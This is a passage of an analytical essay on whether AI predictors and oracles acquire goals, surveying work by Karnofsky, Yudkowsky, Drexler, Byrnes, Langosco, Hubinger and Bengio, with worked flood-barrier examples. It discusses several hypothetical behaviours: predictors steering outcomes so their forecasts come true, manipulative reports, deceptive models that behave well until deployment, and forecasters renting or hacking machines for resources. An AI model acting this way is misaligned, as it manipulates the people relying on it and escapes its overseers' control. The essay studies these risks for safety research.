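Yudkowsky answered the critique later in 2012, listing four parts of Karnofsky's tool that still needed an explanation: how it understands what the user wants, models the world, finds a plan without trying every possible one, and explains the plan to the user.

His objections to the predictor itself concern the model and the search. He pointed out that Google Maps doesn't check every route, and that a program planning in the wider world couldn't check every action. A plan with 20 decisions and 10 options for each has 10²⁰ versions. At a billion predictions a second, Karnofsky's loop would take more than 3,000 years to check them all. A real program has to search selectively, so its answer depends partly on which plans its search method can easily reach.

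Yudkowsky used the example of a Rubik's cube. Anyone can predict exactly what a sequence of turns will do to a cube and count the turns, but he noted that mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. They studied the puzzle's structure and invented new programs, which ran on a cluster of computers. An oracle that could improve on such results would also have to do original research and write its own code. This counts strongly against Karnofsky's hope of copying the human prediction algorithm into faster hardware, because people's best answers depend on methods and machines they have invented, as well as on their brains. But Yudkowsky also observed that people did all this without modifying themselves. The example supports the idea that a predictor would invent methods,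 but not that it would take over a hospital's processors.

The two men also argued about whether anyone could read the predictor's model. Karnofsky wanted to test his proposal on AIXI, the idealised agent that Ring and Orseau adapted. Yudkowsky answered that nobody knows what the inner workings of AIXI's many candidate programs represent, so people can't just ask it about floods or ships. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't work the way he thinks either, yet its designers gave it a display he can use. Yudkowsky considered Google Maps far too simple a comparison. He said the 107 blended algorithms that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, would be much harder to explain.

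Yudkowsky's remaining objections concern the user. Deep Blue, the chess computer, can recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move is a tree of billions of move sequences. Biologists may be unable to check an oracle's claim that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. After taking a dozen such answers on trust, users would probably ask the designers to make the program favor plans that people can understand. The program would then select its explanations by their effects on people. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle answers that death is near and certain, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

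That example doesn't apply to Karnofsky's code as he wrote it, because the code scores actions and only displays the report. It would apply if the designers also scored the report by what it makes the reader believe or do. The danger is real, since a report that nobody understands is of little use, but it comes from how the system communicates rather than from prediction.

Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that nearly all software works as a tool. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, cars adjust their own stability controls, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. These are good counterexamples to the idea that software normally waits for approval, but they don't show that calculation requires a goal. A stability controller can apply the brakes by following a fixed formula, without evaluating other ways to keep the car on the road.

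Karnofsky later became more worried about AI. He had at first guessed that experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned, and that the distinction between tools and agents was probably one of them. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he gave up that view after getting to know researchers in the field. His change of mind was about what the experts knew, so it isn't evidence of a flaw in the pseudocode.

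### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, developed a similar idea for a whole economy of AI systems. He pictured advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which performs a limited task and then stops. His main example is a translator, which takes in one string of text and returns another. To translate well, it may need to know history, chemistry and human psychology. A better translator would know more of each, but its task would still be only to translate.

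Drexler treats predictive models in the same way. One model might take the present state of the world and return a later state. Another might take a proposed action and return its outcome, or take an outcome and return how much people would approve of it. He calls the typical model a "fixed function". Better knowledge and reasoning make its output more accurate without giving it anything else to do.

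Drexler responds that Omohundro's drives arise from goals that concern the future. Google's translation system had no goal beyond translating the current sentence. Long-term subgoals would not improve that translation and would use up computing time. If developers score a translator on efficiency as well as quality, the scoring will tend to remove any planning that doesn't help it translate. Drexler compares this to a race car, which can't carry a busload of passengers. The comparison depends on developers giving real weight to efficiency and to harmful side effects. In the barrier example, the most intrusive option scored best because only accuracy counted.

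In Drexler's scheme, improving the translator is also a separate service. Other systems design, train and test its successor, so the translator doesn't need to improve itself.

Drexler also addresses the worry that reports may manipulate their readers. He proposes scoring advice by how good the result would be if the client followed it. Suppose following the advice to close the barrier is worth 90 to the flood office and ignoring it is worth 50. A plain report persuades the office 60 per cent of the time, and an alarming one 95 per cent of the time. If the developers score the expected result, the plain report gets 74 and the alarming one 88, so the system has a reason to exaggerate. Under Drexler's rule, both get 90. This removes the reward for manipulation but doesn't reward honesty, so something else has to favour the plain report.

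Drexler acknowledges that he doesn't know how many tasks resemble translation, that developers could combine services into a full agent, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge by accident. He also expects competition to favour advice that appeals to people over advice that helps them. His evidence came largely from translation systems from 2016 and 2017. One handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, no more than a system for a single pair, and came reasonably close to the best single-pair systems. This is good evidence that broad knowledge can serve a narrow task, but weaker evidence about a predictor whose questions require new experiments.

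### An oracle that ignores the effects of its answers

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more specific restriction. His oracle searches its model of the world for a fixed number of computational steps and then gives its best guess. Byrnes calls it non-consequentialist because it never models the consequences of its answer or uses them to choose one. He argues that it could never deceive or manipulate anyone, since both require predicting how an answer will affect people. It could still mislead people by making a mistake or repeating a convincing lie from its data.

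The fixed number of steps would deal with a test that Tallinn set for designers of oracles. He asked what the oracle would do with a very hard question, such as whether a given program will ever halt. He assumed that it would prefer a future in which it had the answer, and asked what would stop it from doing harm to get it. Karnofsky said only that this was a reasonable test for someone worried that their oracle was unsafe. Byrnes's oracle would use up its steps and report its best guess, however poor. More processors would produce that guess sooner but wouldn't improve it, so even a system that wanted accuracy would gain nothing from them.

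Ignoring the effects of its own answers is harder for the oracle than stopping on time. A model of the world good enough to predict what the flood office will do will probably include the forecasts the office reads. The designers would have to let the oracle reason about forecasts in general while preventing it from tracing the effects of the one it is about to give. Byrnes has speculated about how to build such a system but regards the problem as open.

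He also suggested that people could extract the world-model from a very capable AI and browse it like an encyclopedia, instead of asking an oracle for answers. The entry on Alzheimer's disease would explain it in terms of a few other concepts, each with its own entry. This removes the step in which a system chooses what to say, but it requires a world-model that people can read, and Yudkowsky doubted they would get one.

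### When nobody knows the method in advance

Suppose the city's engineers write down the whole forecasting calculation, including which readings to use, which equations to apply and when to stop. If asked about the harbour barrier again, their program could correctly predict that the barrier would be shut at midnight if someone seized its motors. It could even calculate how much easier seizing them would make the question. It would still output 0.5, because no step in the program selects anything for its effect on the loss. Better equations and faster hardware don't add such a step, so Karnofsky's conclusion holds for this program however accurate it becomes.

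This argument doesn't hold for every fixed function. A chess program is also a function from a position to a move, but it picks the move by comparing where different moves lead. Ring and Orseau argue that their prediction-seeking agent, a function from its past observations to its next action, takes over its own sensors. The engineers' program is safe because it never compares its possible outputs by their consequences, and someone has to check the calculation itself to know this.

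Suppose the engineers don't know a good forecasting method and tell the system to find one. It generates a thousand candidate programs, measures each one's average Brier loss on the last twenty years of weather, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The system now does rank options by accuracy. But if the candidates can only do arithmetic on stored readings, the search is harmless, because none of them can order a buoy or close a barrier.

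If the candidates can also open network connections, one of them might download the official weather archive and copy out the answers. Its loss would be zero on all roughly 7,300 days, so the search would select it. This could happen without any part of the system understanding what a network is. The engineers would soon notice, since the archive doesn't contain tomorrow's rain, and would cut the connection. They would then be relying on the limits they had placed on the candidates, and could no longer say that the system had nothing to maximise.

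*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* considers one version of this problem, in which a tool needs more data. Karnofsky answers that the tool treats its existing data as fixed, perhaps with a short list of safe ways to fetch more, and can show people what other data would be useful. People could then drop particular steps of human review once experience had shown that the tool's proposals were sound. This is sensible, but each review they drop leaves the program one more decision about what to observe, and a program that makes many such decisions to improve its forecasts is close to the planner Yudkowsky described.

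Karnofsky expected people to work out the prediction algorithm themselves, as he believed they had done for most software that outperforms humans. For the translation systems in Drexler's report, Google's engineers instead chose an architecture and trained it on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and the training produced the method of translation. The engineers knew that the resulting system would take in one string and return another, but they couldn't tell from this alone whether it compared possible outputs by their effects.

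## The case that the training process decides whether a predictor has goals

Anyone who trains a predictor is in the same position as Google's translation engineers. The finished system might only calculate, or it might make plans to improve its accuracy. Which one they get depends on what the training rewarded and which of several systems that score well it happened to produce.

The training program computes the accuracy score, so the score can be removed after training and the network will still forecast as before. A network that had accuracy as a goal would have to choose its outputs by how much accuracy they lead to. Training might produce such a network if choosing outputs this way lowered the loss, but a network can also lower its loss just by learning that falling pressure comes before rain.

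### Two losses

Langosco, the AI safety researcher who described the model that takes over its own camera, argued with a critic on a forum about which kind of network training would favour. The argument involved two losses that look almost the same. Here f is the predictor, x is what it observes, y is the outcome, and E stands for an average:

L_fixed(f) = E over P of (f(x) − y)²

L_deploy(f) = E over P_f of (f(x) − y)²

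P is a record that the predictor can't alter, such as the last twenty years of weather. P_f is the data that result when people use f. Changing f changes only the forecasts in L_fixed, but in L_deploy it can also change the outcomes.

In the earlier question about the harbour barrier, the upstream gauge moves an honest forecast to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The engineers train on old nights, when nobody had a forecaster. A steering predictor gives the same forecasts as an honest one on the old nights, but forecasts 0.99 whenever the date shows that the night is new. The flood office ignores forecasts of 0.9 or less. When the forecast is 0.99, it shuts the barrier 99 times in 100.

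| | Honest predictor | Steering predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the fixed record | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Loss in deployment | 0.09 | 0.0099 |

Training on the record can't distinguish between these two predictors, because it neither rewards nor penalises the steering predictor for what it would do to the barrier. But training that rewarded a low deployment loss would favour steering by 0.08 a night.

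The critic thought that nobody would train on L_deploy, because it leads to systems that nobody wants and is hard to optimise. The training program would have to calculate how each change to the predictor changes the world. Developers are more likely to deploy one predictor, collect the results and train the next one on them like any other records. The critic suggested that this procedure favours predictors with low regret, which is their deployment loss minus the lowest loss any predictor could have had on the same data. The honest predictor's regret is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. The steering predictor's is also zero (0.0099 − 0.0099), because steering makes the question easier for every predictor.

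Langosco pointed out that a predictor could also get zero regret by making the world so random that no predictor could beat a guess of 0.5, or could seize extra computers and do better than anything in the comparison group. The critic replied that the comparison group would get the extra computers too, and that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's numbers, wouldn't settle on the random world. As long as some pattern remains, a network can improve its score on the existing data by learning it, and gradient descent immediately reinforces that improvement but doesn't reinforce destroying the pattern.

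### Whether training would remove steering early

The critic explains why training wouldn't push a predictor towards steering, but Langosco was more worried about a predictor that already plans. He had assumed from the start that the system was trained on fixed data, and he still expected a very capable one to realise that people would act on its forecasts after deployment. It could then work out, without any practice, how to use that influence. He thought a system becomes general by using each new ability to predict better, so we should expect it to use an ability to break into computers for the same purpose.

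The critic asked how gradient descent would build such a network. Before a network could steer without raising its training loss, there would be clumsier versions that sometimes mistook an old night for a new one. On an old night, a forecast of 0.99 has an expected loss of about 0.49 instead of 0.09. A network that made this mistake on one old night in a hundred would raise its average loss from 0.09 to 0.094, and gradient descent would weaken whatever caused the mistake. The critic admitted that this pressure could also teach the network to recognise training better. But learning not to plan to influence the world at all seemed much easier than learning to do so only outside training.

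The critic also noted that many other strange predictors would have a perfect training score. One could forecast well on every night in the training data, then crash or display a picture of a paperclip on every new night. Nobody expects training to produce those predictors, so a steering predictor's equally good score is no reason to expect one.

Langosco answered that the clumsy versions might never appear. While the system is too weak to see any alternative, it behaves just like an honest predictor, and by the time it understands its situation well enough to steer, it also understands that it should wait.

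They disagree partly about the order in which a network acquires abilities. If it starts to steer while it still confuses training with deployment once in a hundred nights, the steering will show up in the loss. If it makes that mistake only once in a million nights, a record of 7,300 nights will probably contain no mistakes, and training will have nothing to correct. Neither had evidence about whether a network would start to steer before or after it could reliably tell training from deployment, and Langosco said he was far less certain of his argument than he would be of a theorem. The critic has the better case about ordinary forecasting programs, which gain little from knowing that they are in training, but that case is weaker for a system that already reasons about people and computers to predict them.

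### Steering by mistake

Byrnes described how a predictor could start steering events without any hidden plan. He was writing about self-supervised learning, the fill-in-the-blank training that teaches language models from text.

In his example, researchers ask such a system to complete a sentence naming a promising material for solar cells. They then train it on journal articles about whichever material it names. Articles about pyrite tend to be confusing, and articles about hematite tend to be clear. To fill in one word well, the system has to consider how the whole text will continue, and the text is more coherent if it includes hematite. So it might answer "hematite" because of the articles it would be given next.

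Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the system gives pyrite a 60 per cent chance of being the right word and hematite 40 per cent. Suppose also that 1,000 articles are equally likely to follow "pyrite", but only 10 are equally likely to follow "hematite". Each complete text with pyrite then has a probability of 0.0006, and each one with hematite has a probability of 0.04. If the system searches for the single most probable text, it picks one with hematite.

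A commenter objected that a consistent system wouldn't be affected this way. The 1,000 pyrite texts together still have a 60 per cent probability, so a system that samples from its own probabilities will output "pyrite" 60 per cent of the time, however confusing the articles are. The commenter also argued that gradient descent discourages this kind of answer. If a system predicts a law about potatoes and the real text is about corn, training makes "corn" more likely next time. Training penalises a wrong word even if it would make later words easier to predict, and never rewards the word for that later gain.

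Byrnes accepted the point about consistency, but doubted that real systems would always be consistent. Someone who thinks that x is likely and y is unlikely, and then learns that x causes y, should usually conclude that y is more likely than they thought. People often conclude that x is less likely instead, and a system that reasons by rules of thumb might do the same. Such a system would sometimes choose answers for their effects, but that falls far short of pursuing a goal across many answers. Byrnes kept changing his mind about what goal, if any, the manipulation would serve.

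He thought engineers could probably stop a system from experiencing such interactions during training, for example by fixing all the data in advance. But he had no good way to stop it from inferring from its general knowledge of AI that somebody would read its answers.

### One record, several objectives

How a predictor uses that knowledge depends on what it learned from the historical data, and the data doesn't determine what it learns. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, lists several policies that an oracle could learn from the same data. All of them give the same forecasts on that data, because it contains no case where the oracle's forecast affected anything.

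| What the predictor learned to do | What it would do once its forecasts have effects |
|---|---|
| Report its estimated probability | Report it, without preferring any outcome |
| Get the best expected score on this question | Push this outcome towards whatever is easiest to predict |
| Get the most total accuracy over all questions | Get people to ask many easy questions |
| Get the least total error over all questions | Get people to stop asking |
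| Get the best score in hindsight | Make its earlier forecasts come true |

A predictor is myopic if it is concerned only with the score of its current answer. Myopia, like any short horizon, removes the reason to give a bad forecast tonight to get easier questions next year, but not the reason to say 0.99 to get the barrier shut. For full protection, Rubi and Johannes want an oracle that is "consequence-blind", meaning it ignores every effect of its forecast when choosing what to forecast.

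They offer one reason to expect the harmless policy in the first row. A predictor that maximises its score has to estimate the probability and then calculate which forecast would score best. On the record, the best forecast is always the estimate itself, so the extra calculation doesn't improve the score. If training favours simpler networks, it should favour the one that just reports its estimate. The argument is plausible, but it compares only two of the policies and assumes the network has no other use for the machinery the extra calculation needs.

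A reader asked why myopia shouldn't simply be treated as the default. The reply was that myopia is probably the more likely result, but no gradient pushes towards it, and nobody can yet guarantee it or test for it. Myopia also might not be enough. A myopic predictor that expects its later copies to choose as it does could accept a slightly worse score now, as part of a policy that makes the questions easier for all of them. On historical data, it would look the same as any other myopic predictor.

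One proposal would add the missing cases to the training data. The engineers hide a small random share of the forecasts until the outcomes are known, and train only on those. The steering predictor has no information about which forecasts they will hide, so it outputs 0.99 on those nights too. Nobody sees the forecast, so the barrier follows its usual pattern and the expected loss is 0.49. Training then penalises steering directly, at least when the steering works through the forecast.

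The drawback is that the engineers have to wait for outcomes and do without some of the forecasts. Rubi and Johannes also point out that people who don't get an answer will ask again in different words. If the engineers release the second answer, the flood office can act on it, and the hidden forecast is no longer free of the predictor's influence. Two separate predictors can cause the same problem, because each may take the other's published forecast into account even when its own is hidden.

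### How simple a goal prediction is

If many policies fit the record, the outcome may depend on which is easiest for training to find. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider this question for large language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They list nine things such a model could be internally, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to an agent that predicts well only because it wants power. They rule out four, including the rules of thumb, because they don't expect those four to reach human-level ability.

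Of the five that remain, two predict the data directly. One is a model of the world with a fixed idea of how its data were collected, and the other allows for every possible source of the data. The other three are agents. One minimises its loss on the current text, one maximises its accuracy over the long run, and one is deceptive, meaning that it has some other goal and predicts well during training because that helps it survive to pursue that goal later.

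The main argument is that prediction is an unusually simple goal. Every good language model needs a detailed model of the world, whatever its goal, and given that model, "predict the next word" takes very little extra information to describe. "Satisfy human preferences" is complicated to describe even for a system that knows everything about the world. To illustrate the comparison with invented figures, suppose that describing the simplest long-term goal takes 20 bits, describing prediction takes 22, and describing human preferences takes 1,000. If each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a goal, deceptive agents with that simplest goal have a four-to-one advantage over honest predictors, but an overwhelming advantage over systems whose goal is to satisfy human preferences.

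A deceptive agent's advantage over an honest predictor could easily be larger, because an honest predictor has to learn more than "predict the next word". It also needs an idea of where its data come from, such as certain websites between 2015 and 2022, and of what counts as data in situations that its training never covered. A deceptive agent can work this out when it needs to, by finding the answer that would bring it the most power. Hubinger and colleagues worry that describing such an agent could be the shortest way to specify a predictor that appears to work. They suggest collecting the data as simply as possible, so that an honest predictor has less to learn.

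They add that understanding its own place in the world does little to help a model predict ordinary text, so it may stay unaware of its situation for a long time. That supports Langosco's critic, since a model can't hide its plans from a training process it doesn't know about. But they expect this period to end, because understanding its situation eventually helps a model predict. They conclude that predictors are probably the easiest kind of capable AI to train safely, but that developers can't safely use a model if all they know is that they trained it to predict.

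### The training of a Scientist AI

Fixed data removes one reason for steering, but chance and simplicity still determine which policy training produces. Bengio and colleagues try to narrow the range of possible policies. Their paper develops the Scientist AI, a design that several of them proposed in 2025. They call its predictor "disinterested" because they don't want it to have a stake in any outcome.

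The argument starts with the training data. Ordinary text is full of people who want things, and a system that learns to imitate it may learn to imitate the wanting. A Scientist AI would therefore learn only from labelled statements. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems are labelled as facts. Everything else is labelled as a claim that somebody made, with its source and date. For example, the statement that the Earth accelerates upwards would be recorded only as something the Flat Earth Society said in 2025. Training also makes the predictor estimate whether each claim is true.

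Suppose the barrier is shut on half of all nights. The harbour master writes "shut" on 95 per cent of those nights, and on 10 per cent of the nights when it is open. A system that imitates text learns that he writes "shut" 52.5 per cent of the time. The predictor in Bengio and colleagues' design should also learn that when he does, the barrier is shut with a probability of about 90 per cent. If the harbour master writes that he would do anything to keep his job, the predictor should treat this as information about him. For the same reason, the design doesn't start from an existing language model.

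The predictor is trained to match a Bayesian posterior. The posterior starts with a prior probability for every possible causal explanation of the world, favouring shorter ones, and adjusts each probability by how well the explanation fits the record. The training loss is zero only when the predictor gives the posterior's answer to every question it can receive, including questions about the future. This would separate the honest predictor from the steering one. Both fit the record of past nights equally well, but the posterior has only one answer about a new night, and a predictor that gives a different answer has a loss above zero. However, nobody can normally compute the posterior, so real training can only approach it.

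The last requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that the training process may not reward, penalise, rank or select any predictor because of what its deployed answers cause. If the city's engineers had run several predictors last winter and kept the one with the lowest loss, they would have broken this rule and probably kept the steering predictor. Under this rule, they could still add last winter's outcomes to the record and train a new predictor on all of it.

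Bengio and colleagues also state the rule as a symmetry. If two futures share the same past and have the same prior probability, the training should treat a predictor the same as a version of it with those futures swapped. In their example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the forecasts influence its direction. A predictor with the required symmetry that pulls the marker right at one point must pull it equally hard to the left at the mirror-image point. It therefore can't drive the marker to +5 from both sides, but it can drive it to 0, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry prevents a predictor from favouring one of two equivalent futures, but it doesn't prevent every kind of steering.

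### A bound on dangerous predictors

If training reached the posterior exactly, these requirements would settle which predictor it produced. The paper's main theorem covers all the imperfect predictors that training might produce on the way. An outside check withholds any answer that the predictor itself rates as too risky. A predictor counts as dangerous if, despite this check, deploying it would multiply the odds of a given serious harm by more than a chosen factor, compared with a system that never answers. A dangerous predictor therefore usually has to underestimate the harm repeatedly.

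The theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If we sort a huge number of untrained networks with random starting values into narrow bands of nearly equal loss, R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad limits how much training can raise the dangerous fraction in each band, which at every step is at most C_bad times what it was in that band before training.

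The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous fraction after some training is at most C_bad times the original fraction, which is at most R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at most one predictor in a billion in any band is dangerous at the start, and that training can multiply this share by up to 1,000. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. If training can multiply the share by up to a billion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

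Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies for each user, or 10,000 errors in the same direction. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 10 to the power of −20,000.

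They say this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the case for a tiny R_shell is much weaker. A single fault could cause all 10,000 errors, for instance if the network had learned to treat any reply in a soothing tone as harmless. If one predictor in 1,000 had that fault, R_shell would be at least one in 1,000, and the same C_bad of 1,000 would make the bound useless. Langosco's hidden planner is also a single cause of many coordinated errors. According to the paper's appendix, the argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where networks vary a lot with little change in loss.

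They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training never searches for predictors that cause harm. Dangerous predictors could become more common only by accident, if they shared a feature that training favours for other reasons. This is a fair argument that training doesn't select for harm directly. But how much more common dangerous predictors could become by accident is an empirical question, and the theorem assumes a limit on this increase instead of deriving one.

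Nobody has measured either factor, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice. They suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors, and testing whether features such as gradients can identify the predictors that fail a stand-in test for danger. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Sampling random networks will also be of limited help, because the low-loss bands matter most and almost no random networks forecast well enough to fall in them.

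Readers who doubt the limit on C_bad can rely instead on a simpler result in the paper. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the deployed system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same outside check. This result assumes that training converges and that the posterior recognises the relevant dangers. The main theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so if the record contains too little about some hazard, a predictor could count as safe and still do harm.

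The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, misuse of accurate predictions, interactions between several predictors, or a prior or record that someone designed to cause harm. The paper sets out what the labelling of facts and claims has to achieve, but it doesn't give a finished algorithm for it or test the design on a trained predictor. So the theorem shows which two quantities would have to be small for training to be safe and gives reasons to hope that they are, but it doesn't yet give a probability for any system that someone could build.

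Bengio and colleagues also consider the objection that a useful predictor can't learn only from a fixed record, because it has to search databases, run simulations and ask questions. They would leave these steps to people or to separate code that people can inspect. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, they want its choices judged by whether they bring the predictor closer to the posterior, not by whether they achieve some effect in the world. But a component that picks its next step by how much it will reduce the predictor's error is already choosing actions for the sake of accuracy.

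## Whether choosing what to compute leads to acting in the world

A component that chooses a predictor's next step to improve accuracy might only ever choose calculations. The city's rain forecaster could decide each evening to simulate the sea before the hills, which would change nothing outside its computer except how much electricity it uses. All sides accept that a strong predictor makes such choices, since no machine has time to calculate everything that bears on a question. Yudkowsky took them as a sign that an oracle needs goals. People dispute whether a system that chooses its own calculations will also choose to rent machines or break into them.

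### The value of a computation

Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) treats each step of a game program's search as a decision "in the same sense as actions in the world". A step is worth taking if the expected improvement in the final move outweighs the computing time it takes.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) defines the value of a computation in general terms as the expected improvement in the final decision from doing that computation and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. An ideal program does the computation with the highest value until none has a value above zero, then gives its answer.

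For the rain forecaster, the final decision is which probability to state, so the improvement is a fall in the expected Brier loss. If it has time for only one more computation, the definition becomes

value = expected loss now − expected loss afterwards − cost.

Suppose its forecast stands at 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.25. The engineers must decide how much accuracy an hour of computing is worth, and here they count each hour as 0.01 of loss. Simulation A covers the whole bay and takes two hours. It would move the forecast to 0.8 or 0.2, for an expected loss of 0.16, so its value is 0.25 − 0.16 − 0.02 = 0.07. Simulation B is coarser and takes one hour. It would move the forecast only to 0.7 or 0.3, for an expected loss of 0.21, so its value is 0.25 − 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.03. The forecaster therefore runs A.

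The penalty for computing also limits how much the forecaster computes. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) proved in *Selecting Computations* that an ideal program choosing among several options does, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty per computation. By the same reasoning, a forecaster that starts from a loss of 0.25 and is penalized 0.01 per computation will do at most 25 on average. If the penalty becomes a hundred times smaller, the limit rises to 2,500.

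Russell and Wefald tested their approach on the board game Othello. Their program beat a standard search program that used the same formula to judge positions, and it examined significantly fewer positions. It chose its own computations throughout and used them only to play Othello.

### An outside action on the same list

Now suppose the engineers add a third option, renting machines from an outside company to run a much finer simulation. The simulation would move the forecast to either 0.9 or 0.1.

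| Option | Expected loss afterwards | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulation B | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Simulation A | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Rent outside machines | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The forecaster now rents the machines, spending the city's money and sending data to a company. It uses the same rule as before, which subtracts one number from another and doesn't depend on where the computing happens. But the forecaster picks the rental only because an engineer put it on the list, with a price and an estimate of its effect. Before that, the forecaster had no preference for simulation A over renting, because it had never compared them.

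In this theory, the designer sets the boundary between computing and acting. Callaway and colleagues stipulate that computations "have no external effects". Hay and colleagues define a set of allowed computations for every situation the program can be in. They also point out that evidence for a decision can come from physical samples of a batch of products as well as from simulations, and their framework treats both the same way. The mathematics therefore doesn't settle whether a metareasoning program will act in the world.

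The table assumes that the forecaster takes one step and then answers. Russell and Wefald made the same assumption in their formula, but also showed that it doesn't hold in general. A prediction task from Callaway and colleagues helps explain why. A program has to predict whether a share price will go up or down, and each round of deliberation gives it one piece of evidence for one answer or the other. If it starts with no idea which way the evidence will lean, or how strongly, the first piece raises its chance of being right from 1/2 to 2/3. A second piece either agrees, which raises the chance to 3/4, or disagrees, which lowers it to 1/2. The average chance is still 2/3, so a program that looks only one step ahead calculates no gain and stops. But if the second piece disagrees, a third will break the tie and bring the chance to 3/5. Counting that possible third piece, continuing raises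 the average chance to 0.7.

Callaway and colleagues trained a program to take later steps into account. It scored about 20 per cent better on average than the one-step rule in the cases where an ideal program would gather more than one piece of evidence.

Engineers who wanted only better use of computing time could, by making this improvement, unintentionally give the forecaster new subgoals. Suppose the forecaster has to open an account before it can rent anything. The account costs 0.005 and does nothing for the forecast, so opening it has a value of −0.005 under the one-step rule, and the forecaster doesn't open it. Under a rule that also counts the rental to follow, the value is 0.125, so opening the account becomes a subgoal in Yudkowsky's sense.

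### Whether new abilities join the list

Langosco expected the list to grow without an engineer's help. He pointed out that a capable predictor already makes thousands of decisions a second about which inputs to attend to, which computations to do first and whether to keep thinking or answer. Training has shaped these decisions to serve the objective. If the system later becomes able to hack its own hardware and get more resources, he argued, it would naturally generalise by using that ability for the objective too. He called this a default assumption and didn't claim that it must happen.

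During training, the forecaster may have learned to do whatever lowers the loss most, or only to run whichever of its forty simulations lowers the loss most. If those simulations have been its only options, both rules have led to the same choice every evening. We therefore can't tell from the record which rule the system learned, though Langosco's step assumes the first.

That assumption has some support, because the first rule is shorter and a system that often had to judge unfamiliar calculations in training would have learned something close to it. But a system that follows the first rule also needs an estimate of how a rental would affect its loss. It has such an estimate for simulation A, from thousands of evenings. It has never rented anything, so it would have to work out the effect from general knowledge about companies, networks and its own hardware, and then use that knowledge when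 it allots its computing time.

In many networks, the part that allocates computation is too simple to lead to acting in the world. An attention mechanism weights each input according to a formula, and training adjusts the formula when a different weight would have lowered the loss. The formula does not compare possible actions, so it has no place for a new kind of action. Langosco's step is therefore weak for an ordinary forecasting network. It is much more plausible for a system that describes its options in general terms and estimates their effects by reasoning, because such a system can evaluate an option it has never tried in the same way as any other.

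### Subtasks and subgoals

One of Yudkowsky's readers objected to the word "subgoal", arguing that a system without goals can't have subgoals, only subtasks. A kettle boils water because it can't do anything else. A search engine is far more complicated but still a special-purpose machine, and nobody had to build it by giving a general problem-solver the goal of searching. The reader added that most software does nothing until it receives input, and that programmers can make a system passive in this way just by not programming it to do anything else.

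As with the forecaster whose buoy sank, the difference would show if simulation A crashed. A program that runs A as a subtask will report an error or go on to the next line. The metareasoning forecaster, whose list contains only the two simulations, would switch to B because B would then have the highest value. If B crashed too, it would output 0.5 and stop.

So this forecaster does pursue a better forecast, but only by the means on its list, which is why it doesn't order a buoy. The reader is right that kettles and programs that carry out fixed steps in a fixed order have no aim. But a program that ranks its options by their expected effect on the loss does have one, whatever we call its steps.

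### How much planning a forecast needs

Some questions take much more skill at choosing computations than others. Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, two AI alignment researchers, discussed online how much planning a predictor needs. Christiano gave an argument that he associated with Yudkowsky and thought mostly right. People solve hard problems partly by deciding what to focus on and which approach to try, so a system that predicts intelligent people will probably have to do something similar. Developers may be able to train a network directly to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, but for harder problems Christiano expected them to train a fairly simple model to control other computing machinery.

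Christiano was willing to call such a model "consequentialist", because training would optimise its behaviour to achieve a desired consequence. Many writers on AI safety reserve the word for systems that choose outputs by their expected effects on the world. In Christiano's sense, the consequence can be a correct answer inside the computer, so choosing simulation A is consequentialist. A reader can easily prove that a strong predictor is consequentialist in this broad sense and then mistakenly draw conclusions that hold only in the narrow one.

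Taylor thought that weather forecasting needs only primitive planning. A neural network could select which weather simulations to run, such as a simulation of the clouds over an important region. Training could reinforce the network according to how much each simulation changed the accuracy of the forecast. The network would then learn the value of a computation from experience.

Predicting what a person will conclude after two weeks of work on a mathematical problem is much harder. The predictor might have to break the problem into parts and solve each one. If it chose unhelpful parts, it would need a huge amount of hardware to compensate. Taylor concluded that its planning would have to be at least as competent as the person's, although the steps might look different. She was less sure that this held for predicting a minute of somebody's thinking, which might need only shallow pattern recognition.

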